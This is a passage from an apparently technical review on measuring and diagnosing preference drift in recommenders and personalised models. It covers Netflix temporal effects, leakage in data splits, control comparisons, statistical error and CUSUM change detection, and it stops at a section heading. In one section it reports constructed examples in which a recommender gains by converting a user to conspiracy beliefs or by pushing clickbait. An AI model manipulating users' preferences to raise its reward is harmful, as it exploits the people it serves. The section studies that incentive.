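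The stale-prior cost uses the later standard because its reference is refitted to the new preferences. That standard is right for a model meant to predict what people will do. A robot has to predict where a colleague's hand is going even if the colleague is tired and would regret the choice. But an assistant that allocates kidneys or savings on someone's behalf has to decide what it should do for them, and a model that perfectly predicts that person's next choice can still be a poor guide to that decision.

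## Records of real behaviour: recommendation logs

Repeated surveys can detect real changes of mind, but only on the questions and dates that researchers choose. Companies that recommend films or products record for years what their customers do without asking them anything, so their logs contain changes that nobody scripted. One log that Netflix released contains more than 100 million dated ratings by about half a million customers, from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005.

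But a log doesn't record what customers wanted. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analyses the Netflix ratings and gives several reasons why ratings can change when tastes have not. Someone who used to give three stars to films they felt neutral about may start giving three stars to films they dislike. Ratings a person gives on the same day also influence one another. And two people with different tastes may share an account, so their ratings look like those of one customer whose tastes keep changing.

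### Lasting and passing effects in the Netflix ratings

Netflix released the ratings for a public competition to predict them. Koren started with a model that ignores time. Suppose the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than that, and a customer called Joe usually gives 0.3 less. The model's baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.9. The model adds a score to this baseline for how well the film matches Joe's tastes. It represents both the film and the tastes as lists of numbers learned from all the ratings.

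Koren then let these quantities change over time. Each film's adjustment can take a new value about every ten weeks. Each customer's adjustment has a constant part, a part that drifts over the years, and a separate correction for each day the customer rated films. The numbers for the customer's tastes have the same three parts. The daily corrections are meant to account for moods and shared accounts, so that one unusual day doesn't distort the estimate of what the customer usually likes.

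The competition measured the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a prediction's error, in stars. A model that left out personal tastes had an error of 0.980 when its adjustments for films and customers were fixed. Letting those adjustments drift reduced the error to 0.973, and adding the daily corrections reduced it to 0.961. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from effects that lasted a single day. In the full model with 200 numbers per customer, accounting for time reduced the error from 0.891 to 0.880, a large gain by the standards of the competition. A model with 20 numbers per customer that accounted for time had a lower error than one with 200 that did not.

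These gains do not show that the model could forecast changes in taste. It can learn a correction for a particular day only if its training data include other ratings by the same customer on that day. Koren aimed to separate lasting preferences from passing ones in the past, and explicitly did not try to predict future changes.

Koren also tried giving older ratings less weight, and accuracy was best with no discount. Discounting helped in the training experiments by Son and colleagues, but they had constructed old labels that contradicted the new ones. Old film ratings remain useful even after a customer's tastes change. If someone gave two films five stars in the same week of 2001, that is still evidence that the films appeal to the same people.

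### Why the split has to follow the calendar

To test a model on a log, researchers hide some of the records and have the model predict them. The student's record covers 80 autumn days and 20 days after her timetable changed, and she walked to the library on 68 per cent of all these days. If the researchers hide 20 days at random, about 16 of the later days stay in the training data. The hidden days then have roughly the same mix as the rest, and the model's Brier score averages 0.44. If they train the model on the autumn days and test it on the later ones, its score worsens to 1.04.

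The random split lets the model learn from walks that took place after the ones it has to predict. It also puts the same mixture of old and new habits in the training and test sets, which hides the change. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) describes random splits as appropriate if preferences are long-term and mostly static, but a test for drift has to check that assumption.

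Many researchers hide only each person's latest action, a method called leave-one-out. This preserves the order of each person's actions but doesn't account for when different people acted. One customer's last purchase may date from 2015 and another's from 2020, so a model can use purchases from 2020 to predict one from 2015. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 recent papers on recommenders that use the order of a person's actions and found that 77 per cent used leave-one-out.

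Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured how training on later data changes the results. They took ten-year logs of films, local businesses, music and electronics, and tested four recommenders on final actions that fell in the fifth year. They then added the later years to the training data one at a time. The change in accuracy ranged from a 38 per cent fall to a 90 per cent rise, depending on the model, the log and the measure. In the most extreme case, one in five recommendations was for a product that nobody could have bought yet. On the electronics log, a network called SASRec rose from last place to second. Some of these effects may come from having more training data rather than from its later dates, since the music log's training set grew sixfold.

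Comparisons of whole splitting methods also find that the ranking of models depends on the split. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, tested eight recommenders on 23 categories of Amazon products. They hid either random actions or each customer's latest ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 to 0.76, depending on the measure, where 1 means the same order. However, they applied the time order separately to each customer, so their models could still learn from what other customers did later.

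*Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models* (Meng, McCreadie and colleagues, 2020) used one cutoff date for everybody. On one of its two grocery logs, the model that ranked first under leave-one-out came third under the date split, by a measure that rewards putting the right products near the top of the list. All seven models scored higher on that measure under the date split. But the date split kept only 1,997 of the 9,238 customers, and the models had to predict more purchases for each of them, so the higher scores don't show that predicting the future was easier. Raw scores from different splits can therefore be as misleading as the drift gap.

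Gusak and colleagues compared about 320 versions of three neural networks on eight logs. Leave-one-out and their most realistic date split ranked about one pair of versions in seven in opposite orders (a rank correlation of 0.71). When they compared only the best version of each model, the two splits gave nearly the same order. The choice of split may therefore matter more for tuning a model than for choosing between very different ones.

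Readers also have to check what a paper means by a split over time. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that researchers use overlapping names for different procedures. A "temporal" split may use one cutoff date for everybody or a separate cutoff for each person, and only a shared date keeps interactions from the test period out of the training data.

Even splitting a log at a shared date does not isolate changes in preference, because products also appear and disappear, and new customers arrive with little history. On a log of beauty products, Gusak and colleagues retrained SASRec with the most recent data before the test, which raised its score from 0.022 to 0.040. They attribute the gain to shifts in preferences and to the additional data, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. A good score also doesn't prove that a model has learned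 what people like. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a simple heuristic had the best results on five of six logs split by a shared date.

### Sorting customers by how much they drift

If some customers change more than others, researchers can compare a model's accuracy across groups instead of across periods. Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, did this with Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing by 99,355 customers. The drift score is the average of three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

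- how much the mix of product categories differs from one month of activity to the next
- how much the customer's average rating varies between months
- what share of each month's items the customer has not reviewed before.

The quarter of customers with the highest scores form the high-drift group, and the quarter with the lowest form the low-drift group.

Bae's recommender, also called MEMOIR, uses a language model to turn each month of a customer's reviews into a numerical summary. It then combines the customer's recent state, the direction of the latest change and a prediction of the next month's summary. The table compares it with three other recommenders. A hit means the model ranked the right item in its top ten against 999 others. Ranking quality also gives more credit for a higher position. Higher scores are better on both measures.

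| Model | Hits, low drift | Hits, medium | Hits, high | Ranking quality, low drift | Ranking quality, medium | Ranking quality, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 8.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| DuoRec | 4.9% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| UniSRec | 12.9% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| MEMOIR | 12.4% | 9.7% | 10.8% | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.065 |

UniSRec, which uses the text of product descriptions, had the most hits in every group. MEMOIR had the best ranking quality in the two extreme groups, but UniSRec's was better in the middle group, which contains half the customers.

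Compared with SASRec, which does not model drift explicitly, MEMOIR improved ranking quality by 49 per cent for low-drift customers but only 5 per cent for high-drift ones. Bae emphasises MEMOIR's lead at both extremes, but a method that worked by following changes in taste should help high-drift customers most. MEMOIR and UniSRec both use product text, which may be particularly useful for customers who keep buying similar things.

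Bae's further tests also give little evidence that modelling change explains the results. Removing the monthly periods lowered overall ranking quality from 0.0643 to 0.0633, and removing the training objective for gradual change lowered it to 0.0642. Limiting the model to 3, 6 or 12 months gave the same hit rate to four decimal places, so either the older months contributed nothing or the setting had no effect. Bae acknowledges that no single component explains MEMOIR's lead over SASRec.

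The drift score may partly measure variety rather than changes in preference. The typical customer reviewed only new items in every month, but people rarely review the same product twice. The average difference in categories between months was 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who reviewed one item a month, picked at random from five categories, would average 0.8 without changing their preferences, because the category would differ from the previous month's four times in five.

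Such a customer is also hard to predict. Even a model with the exact probabilities would have an expected Brier score of 0.80 when predicting the next category. For a customer who chose one category 99 per cent of the time, such a model would score 0.02. A gap in scores between high- and low-drift groups can therefore appear even when no customer has changed and no model is out of date. Comparing each model with a refitted reference on the same customers would correct for this difference in difficulty.

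In Bae's results, SASRec and DuoRec did better on high-drift customers than on low-drift ones. That doesn't mean drift makes people easier to predict, because high-drift customers may, for example, have written more reviews or bought more popular products, and either could offset the harm from changing tastes.

### When the recommender causes the change

The companies that keep these logs also influence what goes into them. Koren cites a figure that Netflix's recommendations drove 60 per cent of its rentals. In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. In Koren's model, part of the rise came from a steadily improving match between customers and films, probably because Netflix was getting better at recommending. Another part was a sudden jump unrelated to the match, perhaps because Netflix had changed the labels on its stars. A model trained on the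 older ratings would have become less accurate even if no customer's tastes had changed.

A recommender may also change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues define this influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first dislikes them. The system loses 100 points the first time it does so, but this turns Bob into a believer, so it gains 100 points each time after that. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will therefore convert him.

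Planning less far ahead does not always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues also describe a system that optimizes only for the next click and so keeps showing clickbait, although this erodes the user's trust and lowers engagement later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid the clickbait. Judging every step by the person's original preferences does not always help either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developers learn his preferences, the system has an incentive to keep him that way. Retraining may not change this, because he would express the same preference again.

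These constructed examples show what a system could have an incentive to do, but not how often real recommenders do it. One proposed remedy, which Carroll and colleagues compare to Carroll et al. (2022), is to judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it. An ordinary log doesn't contain those preferences, because everyone in it was using the system. Under this remedy, a system would also get no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached without it.

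A recommender can make its predictions come true without changing anyone's tastes, by limiting what people can easily choose. Suppose a viewer prefers a thriller on 80 per cent of evenings and a comedy on the rest. Her film service has learned this and fills its front page with thrillers. She picks something from the front page on 90 per cent of evenings and searches for what she wants on the other 10 per cent, so she watches thrillers on 98 per cent of evenings. If her tastes reverse and she prefers a comedy on 80 per cent of evenings, she still watches thrillers on 92 per cent.

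If a service always predicted a thriller, its accuracy would fall only from 98 to 92 per cent, even though her preferences had reversed. If it kept predicting thrillers with 98 per cent probability, the stale-prior cost measured on her viewing would be a Brier score of 0.007. If she had chosen freely every evening and the service had learned her original 80/20 split, it would have been 0.72, a hundred times as much. Splitting the data by date would not reveal the problem, because the front page shapes what she watches both before and after the cutoff.

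According to related research cited by Ji and colleagues, tests on such logs reward new models for reproducing choices made under the old system, rather than for predicting what people prefer. Recording which options each person saw would help. The viewer's choices on evenings when she searched would reveal the reversal, since the share of thrillers among them fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The service could also detect it sooner by sometimes putting comedies on the front page, as systems that deliberately try alternatives do. But if months of thrillers had led her to prefer them, she would search for thrillers too, and the log alone could not show whether she would have wanted something else without the service.

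## Tests that separate coping with change from ignoring history

Comparing a model's scores from before and after people's preferences change is not enough to explain the result. A steady score could mean that the model adapted or that it never used people's history. A falling score could come from an outdated prior or from harder test data. Eight further comparisons rule out most of the wrong explanations.

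| | Comparison | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the model on new data from people whose preferences have not changed | Ordinary variation between samples |
| 2 | Score a prior-free control, which has no learned history, before and after the change | Changes in the test other than preferences |
| 3 | Give the same model the new preferences and score both versions on the new data | New choices that are harder to predict |
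| 4 | Replace each person's history with someone else's | A steady score from a model that ignores personal history |
| 5 | Vary the size of the change and the amount of current evidence | Losses that an outdated prior would not produce |
| 6 | Include the superseded preference among the possible answers | Errors that have nothing to do with the old preference |
| 7 | Keep the input the same length with and without a change | Long input as the cause |
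| 8 | Repeat the scores at intervals after the change | Slow adaptation that looks like no adaptation |

### Noise and controls

A model can score differently on two samples of walks even if nothing has changed. Before the fork, the student's autumn model has a log loss of 0.22 on each library walk and 1.61 on each gym walk. Its average loss can differ by 0.15 between two samples of 100 autumn walks by chance, so a drift gap of that size would not be evidence of a change.

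Fresh data from people who have not changed show how large this noise is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The method it adapts also included positive controls, cases with a known effect. In a drift test, the positive control can be a model that repeats each person's past shares. The formulas for a static prior give this model's expected loss after the change, and if its actual loss is far from that value, something is wrong with the test.

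If the model's score on people whose preferences haven't changed moves by more than the noise, something other than preferences has changed. In the campus experiment, generating new walks from the old preferences with the code that produced the drifted walks would have shown whether the simulator was the problem. When nobody can collect such data, the prior-free control gives a similar warning, as BToM's losses did in that experiment.

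A model with access to history should also beat the control. *TEPA* (2026), which presents a method for revoking an agent's outdated memories, tested agents on users whose preferences had reversed and who gave fresh feedback in the current session. An agent that only added to its memory had a success rate of 0.138, against 0.837 for one with no memory, so the old profile hurt performance. The paper's own system performed about as well as the agent with no memory, with no statistically distinguishable difference. That is a good result for a system meant to discard old preferences, but this comparison alone cannot show that its memory helped.

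### Crossing preferences with routes

Suppose the student's preferences reverse in January, from 80 per cent library to 80 per cent gym, and a new footpath opens that joins the two branches beyond the fork. She now takes the direct branch to her destination six times in ten, down from nine, but the model still uses the old rate. Researchers test it just after the fork, with every combination of old and new preferences and old and new routes. The table gives the expected log loss calculated from these invented figures. The reference always uses the current preferences.

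| Test walks (invented example) | Static prior | Prior-free control | Refitted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences, old routes | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| New preferences, old routes | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Old preferences, new routes | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| New preferences, new routes | 1.43 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The change of preferences explains only part of the rise in the static prior's loss, from 0.25 in the top row to 1.43 in the bottom row. The control's loss also triples between those rows, although the control has no preferences to go out of date, and the third row shows that the new routes alone raise the static prior's loss to 0.72. Comparing only the top and bottom rows for the static prior could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the effect of the change of preferences.

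With the new preferences, the stale prior adds 0.33 nats to the model's loss on the old routes and 0.71 on the new ones. The increase is larger on the new routes because the student now often takes the library branch on her way to the gym, and the autumn model then gives the library a probability of 97 per cent. The share of the total rise that comes from preferences therefore depends on which change the researchers count first, so they should report all four rows. Subtracting the control's rise from the model's would leave about half a nat, which matches neither figure. The control can reveal that something else changed, but it does not measure how much that change affected a different model.

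The reference model must differ from the original only in its prior. If the researchers retrained the whole model on the new walks, it would also learn the new routes, and its loss in the bottom row would be 0.49. The extra loss attributed to the stale prior would then be 0.94, which is a third too high.

Researchers can easily generate all four combinations in a simulation. With real records, they can approximate the missing combinations by reweighting. For example, they can approximate new preferences on old routes by giving the autumn gym walks more weight, until those walks make up 80 per cent of the total weight. This works only if the records contain enough walks to both buildings in both periods, and if her route to a building doesn't depend on how often she goes there.

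*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) has a similar requirement. It divides a drop in performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and it measures the second part on inputs that occur in both periods. For intent models, separating goals from behaviour given the goal is more useful, because a change in the student's preferences alters both parts. More of her walks take the gym branch, and walks on either branch are now more likely to end at the gym.

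Averages over everyone can also hide changes that cancel out. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis by searching for subgroups with large losses. The analyst has to choose in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

### Swapping in someone else's history

Researchers can test whether a model uses personal history by giving it another person's history and leaving everything else the same. If its predictions get no worse, it was probably not using anything specific to the person. A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret.

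Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* with a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories. The history is six other articles linked to the same user, which a trained add-on compresses for the model. The researchers compared several replacements.

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Articles from several other users, matched for category and similar in content | 78.4% |
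| None, in a model also trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in the model trained with history | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

A model trained and tested without user histories scored only 2.3 points lower than one given the right history. Swapping in a random user's history lowered the score by about 10 points, but most of that drop came from the harm done by the wrong history, so it overstates how much the model depends on knowing the user. Removing the history only at test time also exaggerated its value, lowering the score by nearly 5 points, because the model had been trained with one.

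A random user's history also covers different subjects. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between a user's own history and a random one was still 86 per cent as large. The user's own history had an advantage of 0.9 points over one matched for category and content. Its advantage over a similar user's history was 3.2 points for people whose data the model had trained on and 0.65 points for new people (95 per cent interval −1.1 to 2.2).

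In a small test on tagging films, removing the user's history lowered accuracy from 50.0 to 45.1 per cent, but replacing it with other users' histories left accuracy at 49.6 to 50.3 per cent. A model like this benefits from having some history without learning anything about the individual. The result comes from only one training run, but it shows why a test needs to both remove the history and swap it with another user's.

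Shopping data gave a more favourable result. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark built from a shopping platform's records, gave models a search query and pairs of products, and asked which product in each pair the person had bought. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 70.8 per cent of the time from the query alone, 68.1 per cent with another user's history of the same length, and 83.1 per cent with the person's own history. The other user's history was unrelated to the task, so some of the 15-point difference between the two histories may reflect their subject matter.

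For the student, a good donor would be someone on the same campus who walks to the same two buildings but prefers the gym. Researchers should run the swap on data from before the student's preferences reverse. In autumn, giving the model the gym-goer's record would raise its log loss before the fork from 0.50 to 1.33. After the reversal, the same swap would improve the predictions, because the gym-goer's old habits match the student's new ones.

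The swap does not show how a model uses the history. Romanova and colleagues trained another version in which each user was always paired with the history of the same similar user, and it reached 78.9 per cent, almost as high as with the right histories. The model may have learned from the similar content, or it may have used each borrowed history to identify the user it was paired with.

### Checking losses against the theory

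An outdated prior should do more harm after a larger change and less when current behaviour is more informative. The table gives the expected loss, in nats, from using an outdated prior when there are two buildings and the library's old share was 80 per cent. Each case uses a single observation, which points to the right building 3, 9 or 99 times as often as to the wrong one.

| Library share after the change | No evidence | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
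|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Few neural networks would match these figures exactly, but the pattern is still a useful prediction. If measured performance drops by the same amount after small and large changes, the model may be reacting to something all the new data share, such as a different format.

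This test works only if the size of the change varies while everything else stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated IntentFlux, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as they put more outdated requirements into each conversation. But the average conversation also grew from 13 turns to 37, which could explain some of the drop.

Longer input can worsen a language model's performance by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the performance of five models fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as the input grew, even when they could retrieve everything they needed. A length-matched control, like the one in IntentFlux, separates this effect from that of outdated information.

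*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter version, which keeps the input the same size and replaces an unrelated statement with the obsolete one. Both models it tested became less accurate, and every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value. Input length can't explain these errors, but the models may have been relying on what they learned in training, since the obsolete values often agreed with general knowledge while the updates were invented and contradicted it.

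### Old answers and slow recovery

In a multiple-choice test, one wrong answer can match the person's old preference, as in HorizonBench. To measure how often a model would choose that answer anyway, researchers can ask the same question with a history in which the old preference never appears. The results are evidence that the old preference is responsible only if the model chooses that answer more often with the real history.

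Free-text answers need two separate marks. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) marks whether an answer follows the latest preference and, separately, whether the outdated one has improperly influenced it. An answer that mixes the two preferences can fail on the second mark, while generic advice that reflects neither gets zero on both. Mentioning the old preference to explain that it no longer applies doesn't count as an error. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system for tracking changed preferences scored 79.9 per cent and had an outdated-answer rate of 25.7 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100, so neither can be calculated from the other.

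Results soon after a change do not show whether a model will adapt slowly or not at all. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose data keep changing, tracks answers to the same questions across several checkpoints. Depending on the memory system, 66 to 79 of 106 changes were still uncorrected at the last checkpoint. The systems repeated the previous answer in only 9 to 19 per cent of the changed cases, so many of the failures took some other form.

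The questions at each checkpoint should also cover preferences that have not changed. *DynamicMem* (2026) points out that a score can fall because a system has forgotten an old fact or because it has failed to adopt a new one. Separate scores for changed and unchanged preferences distinguish these two causes.

### From results to diagnoses

The table shows the expected pattern for each diagnosis. The last column covers a swap with someone who has different preferences but behaves similarly.

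| Diagnosis | Model after the change | Prior-free control | Refitted reference on the new data | Swapped history, before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on a static prior | Worse, especially with little current evidence, and often picks the old preference | Steady | Much better than the model | Worse |
| Successful adaptation | Worse at first, then recovers | Steady | Little better, once the model has recovered | Worse |
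| Never used history | Steady | Steady, with a similar score | No better, unless the model can use a preference stated outright | No effect |
| Test set changed in other ways | Worse | Also worse | Also worse than before | Worse if the model uses history |
| General weakness | Poor before and after | As good or better | Still poor | Little effect |

Several of these can be true at once. In the invented example, the bottom row combines an outdated prior with a changed test set, and the two can be told apart only by using the other rows.

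The table does not distinguish all the reasons a model may pass or fail. For example, a model may store people's habits in its weights and recognise each person from their usual starting point, as HiVAE may have done. Swapping the history would have no effect on this model, or on one that never learned the habits, but this model would do badly when the habits changed. If the model's score falls after the change and the control's does not, stored habits are a likely reason.

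A model that detects changes and one that uses only the last few days of data can both recover quickly after a person's habits change. The first does better on people with stable habits, because a few days of data give a noisier estimate. It also does better when an old habit returns, if it has kept a record of that habit.

An entirely new goal is harder to test. If the student takes up swimming, her autumn records contain no walks to the pool, so nobody can use them to combine her new preferences with her old routes. The model may do badly because it assigns the pool a low probability or because it cannot recognise the route there. The log alone can't show which, but a simulation or a few walks to the pool on request would help.

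None of the eight tests can distinguish a real change of preference from a change in unrecorded conditions, such as the weather.

### Counting people, not questions

Many walks by one person are much less informative than the same number by different people. Suppose a test has 50 people with 200 walks each, and the scores of any two walks by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The standard error of the average is √(1 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 3.3 times what it would be for 10,000 independent walks, so the test is about as precise as one with 900 independent walks.

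*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that accounts for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the formula raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Another method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the result. In a drift test, each draw should select people and include all of each person's walks. The software package *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups this way and also corrects for the false alarms that come from comparing many pairs of models.

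Comparisons are more precise when both models make predictions for the same walks. If A and B are the standard errors of two average scores and r is the correlation between the scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(A² + B² − 2rAB).

If two scores each have a standard error of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.019, compared with 0.042 for two unrelated samples. Pairing reduces the error in the stale-prior cost this way because the original model and the refitted reference predict the same walks. The drift gap compares different walks, so researchers can pair it only by person.

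More walks do not remove the error that comes from training. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, accuracy moved from 74.5 to 73.5 per cent. A one-point difference between an original model and a retrained reference may therefore be due to chance, so researchers should train each of them several times. When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions can also introduce error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications.

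Several of the diagnoses depend on a score staying the same, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that it did. Romanova and colleagues' interval for new users, −1.1 to 2.2 points, is consistent with no personal advantage, but also with one almost as large as the whole benefit of history. Researchers should decide beforehand what range of changes they would treat as no change, and call a score steady only if the entire interval lies within it.

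Individual results are also easy to over-interpret when a test has few questions per person. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per user, and a tenth of the users accounted for 51 per cent of the total effect of swapping histories. This does not show that personal history matters only to a small minority, because the concentration was almost identical when they shuffled the results so that everyone had the same underlying effect.

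Every gap should be reported with the scores used to calculate it. A model that falls from 90 to 80 per cent has twice the gap of one that falls from 25 to 20, but most people would still prefer the first model.

### Resisting and adapting

The campus study's false-goal test rewarded models for continuing to rely on a walker's old preferences, while its drift test rewarded them for discarding those preferences. Both abilities are useful, but a single score cannot reward them equally in every setting, because the same evidence can require opposite responses.

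Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, used a video game in which players had to predict where a hidden cannon would fire next. In some rounds the cannon occasionally turned to a new position, so a surprising shot was a reason to revise the prediction sharply. In others the cannon moved only slowly and an occasional shot landed at random, so a surprising shot was best ignored. Players learned more from surprises in the first kind of round than in the second. A more recent paper, *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, found a similar difference, which was larger among the players with the most accurate predictions.

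Suppose that one model never revises its prediction after a surprise, another always does, and a third responds correctly 80 per cent of the time, both when the person has changed and when they haven't. If nine in ten surprises in the test are one-offs, the models score 90, 10 and 80 per cent. If nine in ten are real changes, they score 10, 90 and 80 per cent. In both tests, the highest-scoring model handles only one kind of surprise, and the mix of surprises chosen by the test's designers determines which model that is.

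*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) found the same tension in about 30 language models, which were tested on short puzzles. In one puzzle, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one, so a reader would conclude that she will study late there. Learning that she will study late if the library stays open should make the reader less sure of this, but learning that she will study late if she has textbooks to read should not. Models that were good at revising their conclusions were typically worse at keeping them when nothing relevant had changed.

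Training can make this worse. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that teaching models only to resist wrong arguments destroyed their ability to accept right ones, and teaching them only to accept had the opposite effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

A user who changes her mind on her own is also different from one whom the assistant has persuaded. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) labels the two cases separately, along with beliefs that stay the same. It reports that the models that personalised most aggressively were poor at resisting shifts caused by the assistant, while more factually grounded models missed legitimate changes. It tested older models, such as GPT-4o, so its scores are out of date.

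The simplest remedy is to report separately how often the model keeps a preference that still holds and how often it adopts one that has changed. In *MemDerive*, memory systems preserved 91 to 93 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same but updated only 36 to 64 per cent of those that should have changed. An average would have hidden most of that difference, especially in a test where few answers changed.

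When a model has an adjustable setting, such as the assumed chance of a switch, researchers can plot the two rates against each other across the setting's whole range. A model whose curve is above another's throughout is better at telling real changes from one-offs. If two models lie on the same curve, they differ only in how quickly they change their predictions, and the choice between them depends on how often people change and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

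## Detecting a change while the model is in use

Researchers running a test know when a person's preferences changed and what the new ones are, but a model in use has neither piece of information. Often it also has no record of the person's true goals. A sensor at the gym door can confirm where the student went, but an assistant that recommends a restaurant may get no data on whether the user went there or enjoyed it.

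### Tracking prediction error

When outcomes are available, the simplest signal of a change is the model's error over time. In the example of the student with three destinations, the shares for the library, the gym and the café went from 80/10/10 to 10/80/10 in January. For predictions made before the fork, this raises the autumn model's average log loss from 0.64 to 2.09 nats per walk. But a single gym walk gives a loss of 2.30 nats in either term, so a monitor has to average over several walks. In autumn, an average over 20 walks has a random error of about 0.19 nats, compared with 0.37 for an average over five, but the longer average takes more time to fill with January walks after the change.

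Prediction error can also be misleading in the same way as the drift gap. If the person becomes easier to predict, an outdated model's error can fall, so the monitor raises no alarm.

When outcomes are unknown, a second model can estimate how wrong the first one is likely to be. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train such an estimator on older data with known outcomes. They raise an alarm when the share of cases with a high estimated error clearly exceeds its earlier level. The estimator can be crude. In their tests it explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in error, yet usually at least three quarters of the cases it flagged had high errors. However, their limit on false alarms depends on low-error cases not being flagged more often than before.

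A change of preferences can break that assumption, as it does for the student with only two buildings, whose shares went from 80/20 to 20/80. Before the fork, her January walks look just like her autumn ones, so the estimated error stays flat while the model's accuracy drops from 80 to 20 per cent. Just after the fork, the estimated error would be far higher in January than in autumn, although the model still names the right building nine times in ten. The estimate would rise because the autumn model was wrong on 31 per cent of walks that took the gym branch, and these walks rise from 26 to 74 per cent of the total.

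### The cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change one choice at a time. For each choice, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely that choice is under the new preferences than under the old ones. For the student with three destinations, a gym walk adds ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08, a library walk subtracts 2.08 and a café walk adds nothing. The running total never falls below zero:

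W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ln(G′(g_n)/G(g_n))),

where g_n is the nth destination. The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the student's first January walks are to the gym, the gym, the library, the gym and the gym. The total goes from 2.08 to 4.16, back to 2.08, then to 4.16 and 6.24, which triggers an alarm on the fifth walk.

The floor at zero keeps a long stable period from delaying the alarm. Without it, 80 autumn days would take the total to about −116, and roughly 80 January days would pass before it returned to zero. Simply multiplying the evidence causes the same delay when a goal switches.

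*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes two measures for judging such a test: the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and the average delay in detecting a real change. The table gives both for the student, with the total starting at zero. The last column gives a general lower bound on the average time to a false alarm, from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). For a threshold of b, the bound is e^b choices.

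| Threshold | Average walks to detect the change | Average walks to a false alarm | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 830 | 148 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 6,680 | 1,097 |

With a threshold of 5, the test detects the change after about four walks. False alarms are guaranteed to be at least 148 walks apart on average, but the true average is 830, partly because the total moves in steps of 2.08 and so has to reach 6.24 to pass the threshold. At that rate, a service that ran the test on 1,000 such students, each taking one walk a day, would get more than one false alarm a day. Raising the threshold by one step makes false alarms about eight times rarer and adds less than 1.5 walks to the delay.

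Xie and colleagues explain that, for high thresholds, the average delay is roughly the threshold divided by KL(G′‖G). That divergence is also the loss per walk from using the stale prior, before any evidence. An outdated model therefore loses about the same total amount before the alarm, whether the change is large or small. If the student had moved only 20 per cent of her days from the library to the gym, the loss would be 0.16 nats per walk instead of 1.46, but a test designed for that change would need about 30 walks to detect it.

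### When nobody knows the new preferences

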